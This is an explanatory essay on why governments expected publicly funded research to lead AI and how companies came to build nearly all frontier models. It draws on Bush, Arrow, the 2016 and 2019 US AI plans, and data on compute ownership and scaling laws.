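# How governments misjudged where frontier AI would be built

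## What frontier AI is and why states expected to lead the basic research

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. A model may hold that rank for only a few months before a newer one overtakes it. Private companies called frontier labs train nearly all of these models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Officials in the 2010s had not planned for this. For most of the history of AI, governments had paid for the basic research and universities had done it, and officials wrote their plans assuming this would continue.

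Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until the output fits a very large body of text or other data. Researchers measure the total arithmetic this takes, called training compute, in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 190 years to train it. Finishing in a month takes more than two thousand such chips at full speed, so who builds frontier models depends partly on who can pay for the chips.

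Nobody can tell what a finished model can do by inspecting its parameters, so developers have to run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behavior. A tester might give the model programming tasks with known answers, or try to get its help in making a weapon. The score depends a good deal on elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and computing budget to get a model to show its full ability. A low score can mean that the model is weak, or that the tester gave a strong model poor tools and too little time.

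### Bush's division of labor

The assumption behind the official plans goes back to 1945. Vannevar Bush directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organized civilian scientists for military work during World War II, and President Roosevelt had asked him what the government should do for research in peacetime. Bush (1945) replied in *Science—the Endless Frontier* that basic research, which he defined as research "performed without thought of practical ends", belonged in universities, colleges and a few endowed institutes, because scientists there faced the least pressure for quick results. Companies would turn the findings into products, and government laboratories would continue to do mostly applied work. Because Bush considered basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress", he argued that the state should pay the universities to do more of it.

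Bush's figures showed research spending shifting toward applied work. Between 1930 and 1940, industry and government together raised their yearly research spending, almost all of it applied, from $140 million to $309 million. Spending by universities and research institutes rose from about $25 million to $35.5 million. American industry had also relied on discoveries made in Europe, and Bush thought that a ruined Europe could no longer supply them.

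Bush wanted the new agency to fund research without running its own laboratories, and warned that federal hiring and pay rules put the government under a "severe handicap" in competing for first-class scientists. He made an exception for military research, which he argued only a government could undertake because it was secret, expensive and often of no commercial value.

Congress took five years to create the agency, the National Science Foundation, and in the meantime the Office of Naval Research and other bodies built up their own research programs. Carnegie Science, the research institution that Bush headed at the time, calls the model the template for US science policy for the rest of the century. Carnegie may be overstating the influence of its former head, but early AI funding did follow the template fairly closely, except that most of it came from the military.

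### Why a firm does too little research

Bush took it more or less as an observed fact that companies neglect basic research. Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962), economists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US Air Force had set up, worked out why. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay. Any buyer can pass it on for almost nothing, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Patents help somewhat, but no patent system could charge every later researcher who gets a useful hint from somebody else's finding.

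Suppose a research project costs 100 and is worth 200 to society as a whole, but only 40 of that goes to the firm that does the work. The other 160 goes to competitors, customers and later researchers. The firm declines the project because it would lose 60, even though society would gain 100. A government can get the work done by paying a university the full 100 or by paying the firm slightly more than 60. Either way, society gains 100, leaving aside the cost of raising the taxes.

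In general, a firm that captures a share *s* of a project's total value *V* will pay the cost *C* only if *sV* > *C*, while the project is worth doing whenever *V* > *C*. In the example, *s* is one fifth. If projects cost 100 each, firms will therefore skip those worth between 100 and 500, even though each is worth more than it costs. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, where *s* is small because the output is mostly used in other people's research.

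Suppose a strong patent lets the firm capture more of the value, raising its return from 40 to 110. The firm now goes ahead, but the royalties keep some users away, and the total value falls from 200 to perhaps 150. Arrow saw no way around this in a market. Sharing information costs almost nothing, so charging more than that means too few people use it.

Risk adds to the problem, because insuring a research project against failure would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed. The one partial remedy Arrow saw within private enterprise was a corporation large enough to insure itself by running many projects, each small relative to its revenue. But such a corporation may also be a monopolist, and Arrow showed that a monopolist has less incentive to invent. If it already earns 30 and an invention would raise its profit to 70, it gains 40, whereas a newcomer would gain all 70. In a comment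 printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch, also of RAND, put the cost of developing a new military aircraft or missile at $0.5 billion to $2 billion and thought it evident that no aircraft company could take such a risk. In 1962 the government supplied sums of that size, but the largest technology companies of the 2010s could supply them themselves.

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US government support for computing, argues that firms will do some basic research, but less than society would want. The council also described cases in which firms spend too much, as when several chase the same large prize, or when a six-month lead is worth a fortune to the winner but little to customers. It judged that such cases do not outweigh the general tendency to underinvest. Still, a firm's spending depends on the return it expects. If the firm in the example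 comes to expect 150 instead of 40, it will pay the 100 without any help, and may well race its rivals to do so.

Terence Kealey went much further in a 1996 book, arguing that science would do better with no government support at all. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, described Kealey's reading in the history of science and technology as wide but selective. A more telling criticism came from Nelson, who had helped make the original argument. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson no longer believed that basic researchers take little interest in applications, having studied the development of the transistor at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Much basic research starts from a practical problem, and Nelson counted computer science among the fields where it does. Nelson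 still thought that basic findings should stay open to everyone, which had been the main reason for preferring universities and public laboratories. But in such fields, the discoveries universities make and the applications firms develop are much less distinct than Bush had suggested.

Officials mostly kept to the simple version. The White House applied it to AI in October 2016, in a passage quoted in the American Action Forum's *What's Missing From the White House's Reports on AI* (2016).

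### State money in AI before 2000

AI research began with private support. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published on chess-playing machines in 1950, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. IBM sent researchers to the workshop and backed some of the earliest work, but then became less interested. Around 1960, an internal IBM report strongly opposed broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council. Arrow would have expected roughly this from a firm facing a distant and uncertain return.

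The US Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for early AI programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, opened an office for information processing, and from the 1960s through the 1990s the agency provided most US support for AI. It concentrated the money on a few universities, first the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and what became Carnegie Mellon, then Stanford. In the early years it asked for little in return. One MIT project, for example, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives.

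This generous funding narrowed after 1969, when Congress restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. In 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program, with $1 billion planned over ten years. The program's goals included a self-driving Army vehicle, and it committed about 60 percent of its funds to industry. Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the portion for basic research rose from $44 million to $86 million. The United States of the 1980s no longer matched Bush's scheme exactly, because the government was funding companies as well as universities and telling both what it wanted.

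Japan's government gave still more direction. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992 to build computers that would reason by logical inference, using many processors in parallel. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built five models, one with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum, which records the history of Japanese computing, describes the system as the largest and fastest of its kind in the world. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven) concluded that the project's major impact outside Japan was on how governments organized the research they sponsored.

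Britain's answer was the Alvey program. In April 1983 Margaret Thatcher's government told Parliament that it would support £350 million of research over five years in four areas, including "intelligent knowledge based systems" (Hansard, 1983). Universities would do £50 million of the work at full public expense. Firms would do the other £300 million and pay half the cost of it, which brought the government's share to about £200 million. *To every thing there is a season* (University of Manchester, 2018), written by an official evaluator of the program, valued the whole at about £940 million in 2018 money and called it still the largest British scheme of its kind. *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987) set out to explain why ministers who advocated withdrawal from the market had put public money into one of the country's fastest-growing industries. The ministers' own explanation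 was that no single company could be expected to match what Japan was doing.

These programs had mixed results. The contractors for Strategic Computing struggled to meet its most visible milestones, and the market for the specialized AI computers it had encouraged collapsed. The older and looser funding of universities did better. In *AI innovation*, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026) trace deep learning and reinforcement learning, the main techniques behind current models, to federally funded academic laboratories. Their paper argues for more federal money, however, and not all of the early work was American. The Wilson Center's *Research Universities Will Determine Who Wins the Tech Marathon* includes the University of Toronto among the places where the work began. Still, Bush and Arrow had good reason to think that public money would produce the ideas. This did not mean that public bodies,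 or the universities they funded, would build the best systems once the ideas worked.

### Building, access, testing and compulsion

A state can lead in a technology in several ways, and it may lead in some without the others. The most demanding is being able to build the technology, which for a frontier model means having the people, data and chips to train one comparable to the best. Japan's ministry had the equivalent ability for its inference machines. A state that cannot build a frontier model may still get access to one. The most basic form of access is buying the same service as any other customer. Pre-deployment access, which lets an outside body test a model before its release, is more useful to a government worried about what the model might do, and a copy of the parameters is more useful still.

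Access to a system is of limited use to a public body that lacks the technical capacity (staff, computers, data and know-how) to judge it for itself. Judging a system is a separate skill from building one, as DARPA learned from speech recognition. In 1971 it began a five-year program, at $3 million a year, without fully settling how to measure success. One system came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but the researchers and the agency disagreed about the tests, and DARPA ended the program without the planned follow-on. When DARPA returned to the subject in 1984, it agreed on the tests with the researchers beforehand. It then held yearly evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards, which had not built the systems being tested. Companies and universities from several countries took part, including groups that had no government contract. The National Research Council credits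 these evaluations with spreading the best techniques quickly, though critics thought they narrowed the range of approaches.

The last ability is to compel a developer to hand over information, fix a fault, or delay or withdraw a product. This power rests on law and needs no computers, but a government must know what to demand, so it has to either run tests or rely on what the developer tells it. A testing body without the power to compel can find a danger but can only hope the company acts.

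When governments paid for AI research, they could attach conditions to the money. DARPA could require its contractors to submit to tests. Britain made firms in the Alvey program share know-how with their project partners and license results to others on reasonable terms. Firms that disliked these conditions could decline the grant. A company that trains a model with its own money has accepted no such conditions, so a government that wants access, tests or a power to intervene must obtain each separately, by purchase, agreement or law.

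## The White House forecast of October 2016

In October 2016, three months before Barack Obama left office, the White House published two documents on AI from its National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covered policy in general, and *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) set priorities for federally funded research. Officials from twenty departments and agencies, including the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon and the CIA, sat on the subcommittee behind the policy report. The White House had also held five public workshops and collected 161 written comments, so the forecasts drew on a fair amount of outside expertise.

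### Companies as the engine, the state as the funder of science

The officials wrote that the private sector would be "the main engine of progress on AI", and they did not expect the government to build the best AI systems. They thought the private sector would neglect basic research because, as Arrow had argued, most of the benefit goes to others. They defined basic research as research with a long time horizon, done "for the sole purpose of furthering the scientific knowledge base". In Recommendation 13, they therefore asked the government to give priority to basic and long-term AI research, where the private sector was "not likely to invest".

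Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, and a preliminary estimate for 2016 was $1.2 billion. The officials cited economic studies suggesting that the level of overall research spending that would be best for growth was two to four times the actual level. White House economists had calculated that doubling or tripling research spending in every field would be worth the cost. The officials doubted that the budget would allow this and argued for a targeted increase in a few areas, including AI. Recommendation 13 called for a "steady increase" but did not specify an amount.

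The research plan assumed that industry would keep raising its AI spending, because recent commercial successes had raised the returns that firms expected. It also assumed that some important areas would still be underfunded, and recommended federal money for long-term research and for uses without a consumer market, such as public health, criminal justice and national security. The officials had a success story to support this model, in which the state pays while an idea is risky and a company takes over once there is something to sell. DARPA had funded research on a software assistant that learned from its user, and had then pressed the researchers to commercialize it. They founded a company called Siri in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010.

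The officials were fairly relaxed about computing power. They knew that graphics chips had made deep learning practical, and they wanted research into better chips. But they assumed that cloud services, which rent out computers over the internet, would make specialized AI hardware widely available. They considered the barriers to entry extremely low for narrow applications. They worried more about data, and warned that progress would suffer if only a few organizations with valuable datasets and other resources could train and test AI.

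The cover letter called it "very unlikely" that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, would exist within 20 years. The officials still recommended that government track progress toward it. They said a White House subcommittee should watch for milestones and report to senior leaders (Recommendation 10), the government should follow AI in other countries (Recommendation 11), and industry should keep the government informed of its general progress, including any milestones it expected to reach soon (Recommendation 12).

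The White House officials proposed no new regulator. Most people who sent in comments thought broad regulation of AI research or practice was inadvisable at that time. The officials reported this as the commenters' opinion, but press coverage such as Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* presented it as the administration's own. That reading was reasonable, since the officials went on to discuss how existing agencies could adapt their rules for products that contain AI, mainly cars and drones.

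### Who did the basic research

The forecast about basic research was the first to look doubtful. In June 2017, eight months after the report came out, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Google had funded the research and let anyone read the results.

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examines 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. It takes 2012 as the turning point, when deep learning models trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won a major image-recognition contest. It uses conferences in other branches of computing, which deep learning had hardly touched, to estimate how the AI conferences would have developed without it. Compared with that estimate, Fortune Global 500 technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and the fifty top-ranked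 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

Other economists had found that companies in general were cutting back on research. AI was an exception to the pattern the White House had relied on, and the officials had some evidence of this. One page before explaining why firms neglect basic research, they noted that academics and commercial laboratories together did most of the basic research in AI.

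How badly the forecast failed depends on the definition of basic research, which differed between the two documents. In the policy report, basic research could have no purpose other than knowledge. In a footnote to the research plan, the National Science and Technology Council also included "use-inspired" research, which seeks general knowledge with a practical problem in mind. The forecast may well have held under the narrow definition, because few companies pay for research without any use in view. It failed under the wider one, since the transformer's inventors were trying to improve machine translation. The wider definition is also more useful, given what Nelson had observed about computer science, because a forecast limited to research done out of pure curiosity would have been little help to officials in predicting where the important ideas would come from.

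A count of conference papers cannot settle the matter either. Some papers report small improvements to a product, and Ahmed and Wahed cite concerns that firms prefer commercially useful topics and publish work that others find harder to reproduce. The growth of company research does not refute Arrow's argument, since firms can spend enormous sums and still spend less than would be best for society. The mistake was to go from "too little" to "not likely to invest". A reader would conclude from the second phrase that the government and the universities would continue to set the direction of long-term research, but after 2017 they mostly did not.

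### How fast AI advanced

The 20-year forecast runs until October 2036, so it has not yet failed. But the officials were more confident than their own sources justified. They cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more. If the chance is the same every year and reaches a total of 50 percent between 2016 and 2040, it is about 44 percent by 2036, which is far from "very unlikely". The officials called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and sided with what they described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away.

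They also gave readers good reasons to distrust any such date. A footnote cited a review of technology forecasts from the previous 50 years, which found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. Another review, of 95 predictions about AI, found that most had placed general AI about 20 years in the future, whenever they were made. The White House used the same 20-year figure, but predicted that general AI would not arrive within that time.

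The officials saw a "broad chasm" between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general AI, and wrote that decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little headway. When they asked researchers what would show that the gap was closing, some suggested looking for one system that could handle broader and less structured work, such as a robot able to do all the routine cleaning in a house. Others suggested looking for a single method that replaced many separate ones. The most common technical suggestion was transfer learning, in which a model applies what it has learned in one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn Chinese-to-French translation or Russian poetry much more quickly.

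Language models reached the last of these within a few years. Current frontier models translate between dozens of languages, write poems in Russian, write software and prove new theorems, and they all use much the same method. Housecleaning robots have developed more slowly. Still, two of the three signs that the White House had collected appeared well before its 20 years were up, and developers produced both by enlarging systems that had started out narrow.

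The expected pace mattered because the officials used it to set policy. They concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Their argument did not depend on dates. Whether or not the worries were justified, they thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on the longer-term ones. This is persuasive for research funding but less so for government powers. If a state expects only better cars and drones, it can leave each product to the agency that already regulates it. General-purpose models have no such agency, so a state that expects them soon has reasons to want access to them, staff who can test them and a law that lets it intervene, all of which take years to arrange.

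### Whether the laboratories went on publishing

The officials' best forecast was a one-sentence warning that if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive, outsiders would find it harder to monitor progress and the public might become more worried. For some years the warning looked unnecessary, as the paper counts show. Companies hired researchers partly by promising that they could publish, and the transformer was the best-known result they published.

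Frontier labs then began to publish less about their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute and details of its training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders had to estimate how much compute had gone into training what was then the strongest model.

Recommendation 12 was a weak response to the warning, because it asked companies to keep the government informed but did not require them to. Companies that had become secretive for competitive reasons would have had the same reasons to tell officials little. The officials also mentioned research showing that trends in papers and patents often predict new technology well. That method works worst in the case they were worried about, because laboratories that stop publishing drop out of the data. In October 2023, seven years after the recommendation, President Biden ordered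 companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Some of the less prominent advice has aged well. The National Science and Technology Council advised regulators to bring in technical experts at a senior level, and to use temporary exchanges with universities and other bodies to find people they could not otherwise hire. It noted that salaries for skilled researchers were growing faster in industry than in universities. At one workshop Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that because AI systems are opaque, the best protection was to list the bad outcomes and build many specialized tests to look for them. Government testing bodies now do something similar. The research plan also had a section on long-term safety, including ways to keep a system confined during evaluation, at a time when few governments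 took the subject seriously.

### The 2019 update

The Trump administration revised the research plan in June 2019. It received nearly 50 comments after asking for public input, and no respondent wanted to remove any of the plan's seven strategies. The revisers, who called the 2016 plan "prescient", therefore reprinted most of its text in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), with new material in shaded boxes.

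The 2019 revision kept the central premise, that priorities should focus on areas industry was "unlikely to address", but added the words "on their own". The change accompanied a new eighth strategy, on partnerships between government, universities and companies, which was added because of the "fast rise of privately funded AI R&D". Under such partnerships, companies could share data, computing facilities and staff with academic researchers. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who signed the cover letter, also wanted federal research to avoid needlessly duplicating work that industry was already funding.

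The shaded boxes described a different situation from the text they introduced. Companies, with their steady money, advanced computers and large datasets, now exerted "a strong pull on academic research and teaching talent". Ahmed and Wahed quoted this passage to summarize the central problem. They also cited a count showing that large firms hired 180 faculty members away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. That is only about a dozen a year, but each would otherwise have trained students, and the firms presumably hired selectively.

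The revision also took a different view of computing power. It kept the 2016 text, which assumed that the cloud would supply it, but added that AI's need for computing was growing rapidly and called for the country to study and invest in shared computing for research. A presidential order of February 2019 had already required several agencies to give AI work more time on their existing high-performance computers. The order added no new machines, and the larger public projects came later.

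By the middle of 2019 the government had recorded in its own plan that private research was growing quickly, academics were leaving for industry and AI needed far more computing power. It still built the plan around the areas that companies would leave alone.

### Whether "misjudged" is the right word

Federal officials at the time would have rejected the word "misjudged." NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, from the program that coordinates federal computing research, credited federal investment with breakthroughs that were "revolutionizing our society for the better" and attributed American leadership in AI largely to the country's research system. Agencies usually judge their own programs to be successful. But the United States did stay ahead, with companies that drew on decades of publicly funded research, and the policy succeeded if its aim was national leadership.

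The forecast was arguably reasonable given what anyone knew in 2016. The famous AI systems of that year were narrow. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go, could do nothing else. The best-known estimate of how fast training compute was growing, a doubling every 3.4 months or more than elevenfold a year, did not appear until 2018. Someone planning in 2016 on the old rule of a doubling every two years would have expected growth of about 40 percent a year. At that rate, renting hardware from a cloud company would have been enough for most university groups.

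Others may suspect that the government chose to leave AI to the market. The wording gives this some support, because officials described private companies as the engine of AI progress and steered public money away from work those companies would do anyway. The government could also have paid for a leading system at first. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a stronger successor to AlphaGo that appeared in 2017. That is about 3 percent of what federal agencies spent on unclassified AI research in 2015, although this money was spread over many agencies with their own missions, and the research plan expressly left each of them to set its own agenda.

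However, the research plan does not reflect a deliberate choice to leave the most capable systems to companies, because the officials never compared that option with a public effort to build them. They asked where industry would spend too little, and answering that question could not reveal that industry might spend too much for universities and public bodies to keep up. Ahmed and Wahed drew the opposite lesson from the same trend, and suggested that governments might have to provide a "national research cloud" to narrow the gap in computing power.

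In 2016, officials seem to have misjudged two things. They expected companies to stay out of long-term research and the market to spread computing power widely enough. But they were right about who would drive progress overall, and they saw secrecy coming earlier than most. The 2019 update is harder to defend than the original because it printed the old assumptions next to evidence against them.

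## Where the largest models were built after 2012, and why companies built them

In 2012 a university team could still build the best model in its field with cheap equipment. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won that year's main image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network they had trained in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. In March 2013 Google bought the three researchers' small company, and all of them went to work at Google. Ten years later, hardly any of the largest models came from universities.

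### Who trained the models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) counted about 650 notable models. A model qualified if it improved on the best existing result, had historical importance, or was described in a paper among the most-cited tenth of machine-learning papers from the same five years. The study classed a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. A fixed threshold would have excluded nearly all the early models, whoever built them. Academic laboratories built around 65 percent of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and around 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers have built the largest share since 2017, including about 81 percent in 2022.

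Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that were notable only for being widely used, because companies have customers and universities mostly do not. Even so, the gap was especially wide for models that learn from raw text or images without human labels, which include all the large language models. Of the 23 such models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest model from an academically led team was a model of protein sequences, which was trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the US government owns, and used less than 1 percent of the compute of the largest company model.

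The usual source for later years is the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It put industry's share of notable models at about 90 percent for 2024. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gives 91.6 percent for 2025, or 87 of 95 models. OpenAI accounted for 19, while universities built one on their own and five with companies.

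These models come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, and its definition of "notable" is broader. A model qualifies if it set a record on a recognized test, is historically significant, has more than 5,000 citations, has more than a million monthly users, or cost more than $1 million to train (or more than 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is higher). The user and cost criteria favor companies almost by definition. A university model from 2025 could hardly have collected 5,000 citations by February 2026, when Stanford HAI copied the data. The definition also leaves out theory and most studies of how models behave. Epoch AI gives the example of a paper about scaling in board games, which used small models and did not try to set a record.

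Joint work is also easy to miss. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30 percent of its authors come from industry and at least 30 percent from academia, so one with eight company authors and two professors counts as industry. The totals also change as Epoch AI adds models. For example, the PDF of the Stanford chapter lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter lists 59 and 35.

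The 91.6 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of who does important AI research. It is better evidence of who builds the most capable models, since those are expensive and widely used. The stricter count for 2022 supports the same conclusion.

### Who owned the computers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public information on about 500 machines that operated between 2019 and early 2025. Each machine used chips suited to AI training, occupied a single site and had at least 1 percent of the leading machine's performance when it started up. The share of total performance owned by companies rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

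Each machine below was the largest in the dataset at the time. Speeds are theoretical maximums for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and costs cover only hardware, in 2025 dollars.

| Date | Largest known machine | Owner | Operations per second | AI chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 28,000 | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese public sector | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 108,000 | unknown |
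| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 38,000 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 25,000 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | $7 billion |

El Capitan, the largest known public machine in early 2025, cost the US government about $600 million. It had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, for less than 9 percent of the price. The government may have paid less for the same performance because public buyers often receive larger discounts, but the cost figures are also rough. Pilz and colleagues expect 90 percent of their estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true cost. The difference in growth is more reliable. The performance of leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones, so the companies' lead grew by roughly 40 percent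 a year.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset probably understates the private share. A count based on chip sales avoids some of this problem. Using that method, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The other 29 percent belonged to Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms, national laboratories and everyone else.

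A company can build frontier models without owning the computers, however. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, as Epoch AI points out. The White House was right about cloud services to that extent, but it did not foresee how much hardware a leading model would need. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than academic researchers can afford.

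### Predictable returns to computing power

Companies were willing to pay for large models partly because they could forecast how well the models would perform. In December 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that the errors of several kinds of neural network fell along a smooth curve as the training data grew. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with OpenAI, and his colleagues published similar curves, known as scaling laws, for language models.

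A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so on average. Kaplan and colleagues found that if neither the model's size nor the amount of data held it back, the loss *L* depended on training compute *C* roughly as

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *C*₀ is a constant estimated from the experiments. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11 percent. A thousand times the compute cuts it by 29 percent. These are poor returns in one sense, because each further 11 percent costs ten times as much as the last. But the relationship was regular, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

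Because the curves were regular, a company could use small training runs to predict the result of a large one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. If the full run costs $100 million, the largest of those test runs costs about $10,000. The curves also helped companies decide how large to make a model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that the number of parameters and the amount of data should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Under the rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token, a model with *N* parameters needs a compute budget of *C* = 120*N*² operations, so the budget largely determines how big the model should be.

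Scaling laws removed much of the technical uncertainty that Arrow had expected to deter private firms. The commercial uncertainty remained, because a loss curve does not show how many people will pay for a model, or even which tasks it will be able to do. Investors had to believe that lower loss would make models more useful, and each generation gave them more reason to. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could do many tasks after seeing a few examples, and in 2021 GitHub began offering a programming assistant built on a related model. Pilz and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which investment paid for better machines, the machines produced more capable models, and the models attracted users and more investment.

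Scaling laws explain the growth in spending after 2020 much better than they explain why companies took the lead. Company teams already led in large-scale models by 2017, before the Baidu paper came out. Companies such as Google had reason to pay for deep learning because it improved translation, advertising and other products they already sold. OpenAI, which had started in 2015 as a nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The published curves probably turned what some engineers already believed into something finance departments could use.

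### Selling a result without giving it away

In Bush's scheme, a university discovers something and a company later spends money turning it into a product. With large language models, much of the gap between discovery and product disappears, because the trained model that shows what a new method can do is also, after some further training, what the company sells.

Selling access to a model also gets around Arrow's problem that buyers cannot inspect information without acquiring it. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the parameters on its own servers and charged customers for the text they sent and received. A customer can try a model this way for a few cents and see how good it is without acquiring the means to build another.

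Companies also use secrecy to protect their work. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. Besiroglu and colleagues studied earlier conference papers and found that academic teams released the code for about 81 percent of their new models. They estimated that the rate for company-only teams was about 32 percentage points lower, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate rests on 94 papers.

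The scale of spending needed to build a frontier model protects a company even after its methods become public. Anyone could read the transformer paper in 2017, but a rival that knows how to train a frontier model must still pay for chips, electricity and failed experiments. The final training run is a small part of the total. OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the share of final runs at 9.6 percent, or about $480 million. A competitor that copied OpenAI's methods exactly could avoid some of the other $4.5 billion, but only if it knew which experiments to skip.

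None of this protection is complete. Google paid for the transformer, yet OpenAI arguably profited from it first, and all eight researchers who wrote the paper had left Google by the end of 2023. Kaplan and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers. These leaks fit Arrow's argument, but a firm only needs to keep enough of the value of its research to cover the cost.

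### The earlier example with a new return

In the earlier example, a firm declined a project that cost 100 because it could keep only 40 of the 200 that the project was worth to society. The firm's return has since risen, say to 150. It could earn that much by keeping three quarters of the total value *V*, if *V* were still 200, or by keeping the same one fifth of a *V* that had risen to 750. The firm's share and *V* probably both rose. Selling access instead of information increased the share, and a model that can write, translate and program is worth more than a program that only plays Go. If *V* doubles to 400, the firm can earn 150 by keeping three eighths of it.

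The cost of building the largest models rose enormously, which pushed universities out. If the same proportions hold for larger projects, a firm will spend 1,000 because it expects 1,500 in return. A public grant of 100 would have paid for the entire original project, but it now buys a model with a tenth of the compute, which few people will use if the larger one is available.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft from their earnings reports. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spent the price of El Capitan roughly every six hours. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, compared with about $250 billion in 2024 and, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, about $410 billion in 2025.

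Some of this money has little to do with frontier models. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the quarter, and the rest went to warehouses and other uses. Cloud companies also rent chips to all kinds of customers, and Google and Meta use many chips to choose advertisements. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier labs.

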